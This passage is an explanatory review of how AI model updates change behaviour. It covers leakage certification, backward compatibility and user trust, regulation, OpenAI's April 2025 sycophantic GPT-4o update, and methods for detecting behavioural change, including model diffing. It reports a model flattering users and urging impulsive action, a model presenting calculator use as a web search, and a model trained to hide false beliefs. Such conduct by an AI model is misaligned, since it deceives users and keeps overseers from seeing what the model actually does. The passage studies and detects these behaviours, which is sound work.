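| Qwen 7B | Relabelling | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Llama 8B | Medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama 8B | Legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
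| Llama 8B | Relabelling | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

The relabelling figures make the method look more effective than it is, because part of the reduction comes from suppressing the accidental rule about letters. Compared with the update that used shuffled options, anchoring reduced leakage about fourfold, from 7.9% to 1.8% for Qwen.

Anchoring also reduced the benefit of medical training. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary Qwen update gained 2.8 points, while the anchored versions gained 1.5 to 2.2. Because anchoring limits welcome changes outside the scope as well as unwelcome ones, it would be a poor choice for a developer who wanted truthfulness learned in one field to spread to others.

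The ordinary queries used for anchoring have to resemble the ones the developer wants to protect. Multiple-choice questions from other collections worked nearly as well as those from the original pool, but a similar penalty on general chat text barely helped. Including questions inside the scope among the anchoring queries made no difference. Anchoring worked less well on Mistral than on the other models and did not reliably bring its leakage below 5%.

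### A certificate that allows continuous checking

To measure leakage, the developer runs the old and new versions of the model on randomly chosen queries outside the update's scope and counts how often their decisions differ. A low figure from a sample could be luck, so Usama and Qadir issue a certificate only if the sample provides strong evidence that leakage is below a stated tolerance, such as 5%.

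People like to check results as they come in and stop when the results look good, but an ordinary 95% confidence limit assumes a single check. In a simulation with a leakage tolerance of 2%, Usama and Qadir recalculated such a limit after every five queries and stopped the first time the update passed. They wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, instead of the intended 5%.

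One of the two solutions works like a series of bets against the claim that leakage is at or above the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets as though the true leakage were some lower rate $q$. Each unchanged answer multiplies the stake by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$, and each changed answer multiplies it by $q/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $q=1\%$, an unchanged answer raises the stake by about 4%, while a changed answer cuts it by 80%.

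If leakage is 5% or more, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every answer and issue the certificate as soon as it reaches 20. That takes 73 unchanged answers in a row, or 112 if one early answer changes. Nobody knows the true leakage beforehand, so Usama and Qadir split the stake among several values of $q$. In the same simulation, this method wrongly certified 3.3% of the updates.

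None of the ordinary LoRA updates received a certificate at 5%. The six anchored updates in the table did, after 200 to 1,750 queries, with $\beta=1$ or a stronger setting. All six succeeded again when Usama and Qadir retrained them with new random seeds and tested them on 11,951 held-out queries.

Four ordinary updates in a row changed 19.0% of Qwen's answers and 41.1% of Llama's outside all the declared scopes, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% for four anchored updates. But the certified limits for successive updates add up. If each limit is 5%, the combined limit reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

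A certificate for the average can also hide a near-total change in one group of questions. One anchored version of the false-facts update changed only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the scope overall, but about 90% of its answers about facts similar to the edited ones. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying each important group separately.

### Why the method does not cover open conversation

The certificates cover outputs that amount to a choice. They largely held when the models wrote out their answers to the same multiple-choice questions, but other formats were harder. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning on mathematics changed only 3.4% of multiple-choice answers outside mathematics, but the substance of 36.3% of short factual answers. A developer who tested only multiple-choice questions would have thought the update was well contained.

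On 2,000 open-ended chat prompts, even unchanged models failed. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects tiny rounding errors in the calculations. In a long response, one such error can change a word, and every later word depends on the ones before it. Changing only the batch size altered the substance of 11.4% of Llama's responses and 21.4% of Qwen's. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51%, so they clearly had an effect beyond this noise. Anchored updates changed less, but none qualified for a certificate for 5% or even 10%. Usama and Qadir used another language model to judge whether the substance had changed, and did not check its error rate against human judgements.

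Each update in the study trained the model on a single task, with at most a few thousand examples. Commercial providers train on many tasks at once, so their leakage could be higher or lower. Few of them could declare a narrow scope for a new general-purpose model anyway.

The clerk can't anchor a model she doesn't train. If she had saved the old version's answers, though, she could use the counting method, because choosing a date in a booking form is similar to answering a multiple-choice question. She would have to choose a subset of messages before seeing the new answers and draw messages from it at random.

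## How an update misleads people who had learned when to trust a system

Many people who rely on AI at work never test it, and an update can lead them into wrong decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019; a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may go on accepting its predictions for them.

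Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients, 20 of them elderly. The old version is right about all 20 and wrong about five of the other patients. The new version corrects those five errors but makes two new ones, both about elderly patients. If she accepts every prediction about an elderly patient and works out the other cases correctly herself, she makes no wrong decisions with the old version and two with the new one. The corrections don't help her, because she wasn't relying on those predictions.

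### Measuring and training for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility score* of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{inputs that both versions get right}}{\text{inputs that the old version gets right}}.$$

In the example this is 93/95, or about 98%, but for the elderly patients alone it is 18/20, or 90%. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. It is locally compatible with one person's beliefs if this holds for the inputs on which that person trusts the system. The doctor needs only local compatibility, but a developer with thousands of users can't track what each one believes.

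Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary retraining is by training classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The classifiers predicted repeat offences, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The larger training set always improved their ability to rank cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Most updates are probably less disruptive, because few developers start from 200 examples and a classifier trained on so few is often right by luck.

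Ordinary training takes no account of the old version's answers. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors:

$$L_c=L+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{old version right}]\,L,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on a training example and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a mistake counts double if the old version got that example right. Each value of $\lambda$ produces a different model, so a developer can plot performance against compatibility and choose a point on the curve. In all three tasks, the first gains in compatibility cost little performance, but the later ones cost much more. A developer who ignores compatibility may therefore be giving up some of it for almost nothing.

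### An experiment with a more accurate assistant

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how an update affects people. Players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents and accepting wrong advice costs 16. Players can also have the game compute the right answer, which earns nothing. The true answers are random, so nobody can get better at the task itself. But Marvin's errors follow a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, and players can work out the pattern from the result of each round.

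Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and an update halfway through the 150 rounds raised this to 85%. For one group of players, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For a second, it narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. For a third, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right. The first two groups, whose updates introduced no new errors, did better than they would have without an update. The third did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

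The payoffs help explain this. A player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. If the update introduces errors on 5% of objects and the player keeps following the old pattern, average earnings drop to 2.2 cents, because each new error costs the 16-cent fine plus the 4 cents the player would have earned. The player loses 1 cent per round, when the most anyone could gain from the update is 0.2 cents. Without the fine, the loss would be only 0.2 cents. The result therefore depends on the large fine for mistakes, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes fields such as medicine.

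In the game, performance recovered as players learned the new pattern, but they saw the result of every decision immediately. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answers. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in everyday use. The doctor waits up to 30 days to find out whether a patient returns. If she enrols the patient in a support programme and the patient stays well, she can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

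Once users do notice errors, they may overreact. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five predictions with misleading confidence levels caused a lasting loss of trust. When only one type of input was affected, trust fell for that type. The doctor might therefore keep distrusting predictions about elderly patients even after a later update corrected them.

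### Whether people notice an update

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell that a model has changed. Their 252 participants looked through face-recognition search results for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software chose at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021. The older model returned an average of 378 results per search, while the newer one returned an average of 20 and ranked correct matches much higher.

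After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. The screen displayed the number of results for both searches, but this made no significant difference to their answers. They relied on how accurate the model seemed, which also depended on the photograph. In this experiment, a user's impression that the model had changed was therefore not evidence of an update. People who had used one model for months might do better.

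Participants rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which model they were using. They found 63% of the correct matches in the new model's results and 56% in the old model's, and were no more likely to choose a wrong match with the new model. These percentages exclude matches that the model failed to retrieve, so they probably understate the benefit of the update.

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that it had a new model, but not how it differed from the old one. The users could switch between the two models and kept diaries for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Knowing about the update led them to compare the models, but they gave conflicting explanations of how the two differed. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

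People can judge an update better if they see a case where the old and new versions' scores differ most. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people train a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid by correcting its moves. The software then offered a new version that fitted their corrections. Some participants saw the two versions side by side on the board where they had just corrected the agent, and others saw them on the board where the versions' scores differed most. When the new version was worse across all boards, the first group correctly rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 73% for the second. The experimenters had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

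The familiar board misled people because an update can improve the agent on that board and make it worse on others. Among participants who saw no comparison, 74% of updates improved the score on the familiar board, but only 65% improved the average across all boards. The doctor could make the same mistake by trying the new version on a few patients she remembers well. Someone has to run and score both versions to find the most revealing cases, and the developer can do that more easily than she can.

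### Training methods after 2019

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, looked for better ways to prevent new errors in image classifiers. In their simplest experiment, they updated the network by retraining it on the same data from a different random starting point. They tested several methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The table shows the new version's error rate and its negative flips, counted as a share of all images, not only those the old version got right.

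| Training method | ImageNet errors | ImageNet negative flips | iNaturalist errors | iNaturalist negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| Extra weight on examples the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| 16 networks per version | 26.0% | 1.7% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The second method has the same form as Bansal and colleagues' penalty. It barely helped on ImageNet and made matters worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weight large enough to have an effect makes the network memorise the examples. Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new version to produce outputs close to the old version's, with a larger penalty for differences on examples the old version got right:

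$$\text{penalty}=\big(\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{old version right}]\big)\times\text{distance between the two outputs}.$$

The best setting was $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$. On ImageNet this raised the compatibility score from about 91% to 97%, and the error rate rose by only 0.2 points.

Bansal and colleagues had also tried imitating the old version, but this worked less well than penalising new errors. They said this was because their old classifiers were inaccurate and gave unreliable probabilities. Yan and colleagues' old network had the same training data as the new one, so it was a much better model to imitate. Compared with ordinary training, imitation lost more accuracy when the new network was larger and better. A larger network reduced the error rate by 4.4 points with ordinary training and by 3.7 points with focal distillation, but focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.9%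 to 2.9%.

Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version worked best because it evens out the quirks of individual networks, but it requires 16 times the computation. Later researchers tried to get the same benefit from a single network. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new networks into one reduced negative flips as much as running them all.

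*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) extended this work to language models. Developers often adapt a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and must train a new one when the general model changes. Echterhoff and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 1 and Llama 2, two generations of Meta's open-weight model. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, accuracy hardly changed (72.7% and 72.9%), but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong.

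They then trained the new adapter further, to match the ordinary new version on tokens the adapter predicted correctly and the old version on all other tokens. Negative flips fell by 41%, to 6.1% of answers, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Some of that reduction comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors will make fewer new ones. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. On this measure the reduction is about 21%.

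The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. For two updates of Microsoft's small Phi models, it changed the number of negative flips on HellaSwag by less than 8%, and in one case the number rose. Echterhoff and colleagues also don't cover updates that change how a model divides text into tokens, such as the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

They argue that a new version should also preserve some of the old version's wrong answers if it can't correct them, because users may have found ways to cope with those errors. The furniture shop clerk's rule for swapping day and month is one such way of coping. Usama and Qadir's anchoring also preserves wrong answers.

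### Hatherley's argument about update opacity

A doctor who notices that the new version gives a different result for a patient still has to decide which version to trust. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this difficulty *update opacity*. It occurs when an expert user can't say why the current version and a previous one give different outputs for the same input. Ordinary explanations of AI decisions don't solve the problem, because they cover one version at a time.

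Hatherley imagines a system that gives different diagnoses to two patients with the same symptoms and medical history, one seen before an update and one after it. The change might be a correction or a new mistake, and a doctor who can't tell which may defer to the new version because it is newer. Hatherley also argues that people will take longer to adjust if they don't understand what has changed. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both could get conflicting diagnoses from two versions in use at the same time.

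One objection is that human experts also change their minds without explaining themselves. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that small changes in training can alter a system's behaviour dramatically, and that one system affects far more decisions than one expert does. The first reply needs some adjustment for chatbots, because they can also answer questions about their reasoning. But their answers may not describe how they reached a decision, and a new version usually has no record of how the old one reached its decisions.

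Hatherley considers seven remedies and finds difficulties with each.

| Remedy | What it offers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single outputs | A reason for the current answer, such as the important areas of a scan | They are approximate, can be falsely reassuring and cover only one version |
| Model reports | Test results and known limitations | Developers often fail to revise them, and they are too general for individual cases |
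| Testing the new version | Evidence that it performs better overall | People and system together may still do worse |
| Explanations comparing two versions | A reason why similar cases got different answers | They would also be approximate, and give users more to read |
| Update cards | A list of changes after each update | They are impractical for frequent updates and don't explain changes in reasoning |
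| Compatible updates | Fewer surprises for users | They limit improvement, and some conditions, such as sepsis, have no agreed test for the right answer |
| Interpretable models | Reasoning that users can follow in every version | Critics expect them to be less accurate |

Hatherley favours interpretable models, such as small decision trees, for high-stakes decisions until something better is available. He notes that they often perform as well as opaque ones, and that a slightly less accurate system could still lead to better decisions if people understand it. This advice is more useful for a system that predicts readmissions than for a general-purpose chatbot, which nobody could build as a small decision tree.

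His objection to compatible updates is too strong for some cases. Yan and colleagues removed more than half of the negative flips with a loss of 0.2 points of accuracy, and Echterhoff and colleagues' most successful updates became more accurate. The objection holds when the new version is much better than the old. An update card may not need to explain the new version's reasoning to a doctor. Knowing that the new version makes more errors on elderly patients would be enough for her to start checking those predictions.

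Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, take a similar view. To them, saying why an output changed means understanding enough to act appropriately, and telling users about every update would overwhelm them. They propose that the provider keep a list of measurements $m$, such as accuracy and stability across groups of patients, and inform users of an update at time $t$ if

$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),m(t)\big)>\varepsilon,$$

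where $t_0$ is the date when the system entered use, $\Delta$ measures how far the results have moved since then, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold set for the particular use. Because the comparison is always with the original version, a series of small changes can also trigger a notice.

In the proposal's example, a hospital system recommends where to treat stroke patients. An update slightly improves its overall performance, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. Doctors would see a short notice, with a link to details, on the screen where they make the decision. But the rule can trigger a notice only if the measurements reflect the change. If the provider doesn't track recommendations for elderly patients, the improved overall score could keep the update below the threshold for a notice.

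### What regulators require after an update

Regulators also have to decide which updates need attention. If manufacturers needed new approval every time they retrained a medical system, they would have a reason to leave outdated versions in use. US and EU rules both let a provider set out certain changes in advance.

In the United States, a manufacturer can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the framework as combining a list of expected changes with a protocol for making them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors the device in real use. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, as long as it carries out the protocol's checks for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

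The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show, before selling a system, that it meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider has to repeat this conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the requirements. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider decided in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count, but the provider still has to record them and monitor the system in use.

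Suppose the doctor's readmission system is high-risk under the Act. If it continues to learn and the provider documented this kind of retraining in advance, the new version needs no new assessment. If the provider did not foresee the retraining, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the retraining affects compliance. Ferrario and Hatherley say that shifts in performance between groups can matter, but a provider could point to the rise in overall accuracy. Even a full reassessment, which would establish whether the new version meets the requirements, would not show which cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

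Ferrario and Hatherley describe how this could leave nobody clearly responsible. Four days after the update to the stroke system, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows a recommendation not to transfer a patient, whose condition then worsens. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was introduced, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

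A hospital can test an update itself, much as practitioners with their own test sets do. It already knows which of last year's patients came back, so it could run the new version on last year's records before any doctor relies on it, and calculate the compatibility score for elderly patients separately. It would need the old version's predictions for the same patients, and would have to make sure that the developer had not trained the new version on those records.

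## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the search for changes no test covers

A hospital can check an update against last year's records because it knows which errors to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and none of its release tests measured the update's main fault. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted, and many had begun to ask it for personal advice.

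Some of those users had presumably learned to expect ChatGPT to point out the flaws in a plan. After the update it did so less reliably, and they had little chance of noticing, because undeserved praise reads much like the deserved kind.

### How useful changes combined into a fault

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in one model. The model first learned from examples of ideal responses and then went through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored its responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The model's behaviour therefore depended on the weight given to each signal.

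The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

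An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for a response is

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the score from signal $i$ and $w_i$ is that signal's share of the weight. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the weight, the frank response still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the engineers add two such signals with 20% each, the flattering response wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A test of either signal alone would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and some of the April changes were not reward signals, but the same thing can happen whenever engineers test changes separately and release them together.

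### Why the review did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the combined model too. Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in these tests and had trained the updated model to earn better ratings. A rise in ratings could therefore mean either that the responses had improved or that the model had learned to please users.

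The only warning came from experts inside OpenAI who talk to each new model before release. Some of them reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to a few people's unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

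OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but the company had not turned any of this work into a release test. In sensemaking terms, the expert testers had experienced the surprise that usually starts the process, but nobody took the next steps. If someone had written a few dozen prompts containing bad plans and tried them on both versions, the testers' unease might have become a hypothesis supported by evidence.

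### The instruction patch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The company monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

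People who used GPT-4o throughout that week therefore dealt with the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and then the old version again. A rollback is the only kind of update that can justify relying on old hypotheses again, because it restores a version people have already observed. This rollback may not have done so completely, because OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use afterwards, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

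OpenAI did not proactively announce the first change because it had expected the update to be subtle, and the release notes contained too little detail. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had become more enthusiastic about their ideas had to work out for themselves whether the cause was a change in the model or an improvement in the ideas.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and consider a trial phase for volunteers. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

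OpenAI was using the sycophancy tests by August 2025. While training GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ones, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. These are large improvements, but if the test scores responses much as the training reward did, part of the gain may be the model learning what that scoring method penalises. In October 2025, OpenAI compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model and published results for new test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

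Those tests cover faults that OpenAI already knew about. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method the company developed to find new ones. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last response and has the unreleased model write another. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. Other language models then count how often each known kind occurs, and OpenAI repeats the count after release to check its forecast.

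OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The audit would have found "calculator hacking", where the model used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, before the release of GPT-5.1. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the traffic it studied, so the audit's record is a single retrospective success.

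The forecasts of how often known faults would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Among faults whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, because many of the rates had hardly changed. It was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially. But it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2.

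If applied to the April 2025 update, this method would probably have produced many flattering responses, since the fault was common enough for OpenAI to recognise within days. To catch the fault, the audit would still have had to classify flattery as misbehaviour. Rare faults are harder to detect, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The study also left out traffic from companies that connect their own software to the models, so it would have missed a fault confined to a furniture shop's delivery dates.

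OpenAI also searches conversations after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, identify what the assistant did wrong, and group similar cases. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro but described ambiguously what it should delete, and the macro deleted entire rows of data. The search also reproduced well-known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, although nobody had specified them in advance. The method may miss sycophancy, though, because flattery often improves the user's mood.

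### Finding a change without a prior hypothesis

Rerunning stored tests can reveal a behaviour that nobody anticipated only if it happens to make an existing test fail. Writing more tests helps only with faults that someone can imagine beforehand.

*Model diffing* means comparing two models to find how they differ, without first choosing what to test. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains, a programmer who has to approve an update to a million lines of code can read only the 50 that changed. Comparing language models' weights this way doesn't help, because training can change all of them slightly and no single weight has a readable meaning. Researchers therefore compare either what the models write or the patterns of activity inside them.

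### Comparing what two models write

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only the models' responses. It works as follows:

1. Both models respond to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, another language model reads the two responses and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
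3. The software replaces the models' names with a neutral label and converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups descriptions with similar meanings.
4. The language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
5. The software assigns the behaviour to whichever model most of the descriptions in the group named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the group.
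6. A language model acting as judge checks each hypothesis on the original responses and then on responses to 500 new prompts. It does not know which model the hypothesis names, and the software shuffles the order of the two responses.

The steps roughly follow the stages of sensemaking, but software applies them to far more text than the furniture shop clerk could read.

The last step needs new prompts because a group can pass the 65% rule by chance. Even if two models were identical, at least seven descriptions in a group of ten would name the same model about 34% of the time.

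Kempf and colleagues also wanted to know what makes one diffing method better than another, and proposed five criteria. Two of them come from the judge's verdicts on the new prompts. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is how often the behaviour appears, and its *accuracy* is how often the hypothesis names the right model when it does:

$$f=\frac{\text{prompts where the judge picks either model}}{\text{all prompts}},\qquad a=\frac{\text{prompts where it picks the predicted model}}{\text{prompts where it picks either model}}.$$

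Earlier work had used a single score, equivalent to $f(2a-1)$. That score is 0.1 both for a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the predicted model, and for one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. A user can rely on the first hypothesis when the behaviour appears, but the second is little better than chance.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of hypotheses that pass the judge's check on the original responses. Finally, three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it would be if true and how abstract it was. "Uses the vertical bar more often" is very concrete, while "gives unethical advice" is abstract.

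The competing method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. If $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the text, the autoencoder finds

$$h\approx\sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a *feature*, a fixed pattern of activity, and nearly all of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to guess what it represents, which might be the syntax of a table or a tone of encouragement. In this method, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the responses of both models under comparison. The software counts how often each feature is active for each model's responses, picks the features with the largest differences, and has a language model describe them. The method therefore looks inside the model that reads the responses, but not inside the models that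 wrote them.

### What the comparison found

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models. In two of the pairs, researchers had fine-tuned one model to change its behaviour. The third pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Models | Main difference | Method using a language model | Method using a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Found | Found, in less direct terms |
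| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | The assumption about gender | Missed | Missed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | Not known beforehand | Found more tables | Found more tables and more mathematical notation |

For the Qwen pair, the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical or dangerous advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 new prompts. All 17 verdicts would fall on the predicted side by chance only about once in 130,000 times. The simpler method also found that the fine-tuned model's responses were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, a difference the other method missed.

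The Gemini comparison is the closest to an ordinary update, and both methods found differences that Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of them by counting: the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A company that feeds such responses into its own software would want to know this, as GPT-4's customers would have wanted to know about its formatting marks in 2023. But many of the other hypotheses were unreliable. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the simpler method and 72.3% for the autoencoder, where guessing would give 50%. For the two fine-tuned pairs, both methods averaged more than 87%.

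Overall, the methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler one produced more abstract hypotheses in all three comparisons and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Most of their findings were not very interesting, with average interest ratings between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5. The result justifies trying the simpler method first, but three pairs are a small sample, and the language models used as judges sometimes gave self-contradictory verdicts. The five criteria also can't measure how many real differences a method misses.

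The Gemma pair shows how a method can miss the change it is meant to find. When asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, the fine-tuned model answered as if the user were a woman. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption, and even on those it appeared in less than 7% of responses, no more often than in the original model. Output-only diffing doesn't require a hypothesis, but someone still has to choose the prompts, and that choice limits what the comparison can find.

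### Comparing the scores behind each word

A language model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next, and then writes only one of them. Fine-tuning can change many scores without changing the token that appears, so the scores can reveal changes that the text hides. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare them on ordinary web text. For a context $x$ and a possible next token $v$, they calculate

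$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. With their suggested settings, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count which tokens come up most often.

They tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training works, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. Although they asked the model no questions about these topics, the list of rising tokens included "chocolate" and words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The choice of text mattered here too, since a belief about colour words in Spanish responses showed up only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

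A token can show a tester where to look, but not what has changed. Someone who sees "chocolate" near the top of the list still has to ask the model about recipes and notice what is odd about its answers. Kocher and colleagues therefore also gave the lists to an AI agent and had it work out what a model had learned in fine-tuning. The agent did better with their lists than with lists from an earlier method based on activations, even when the training data was diluted with ordinary text.

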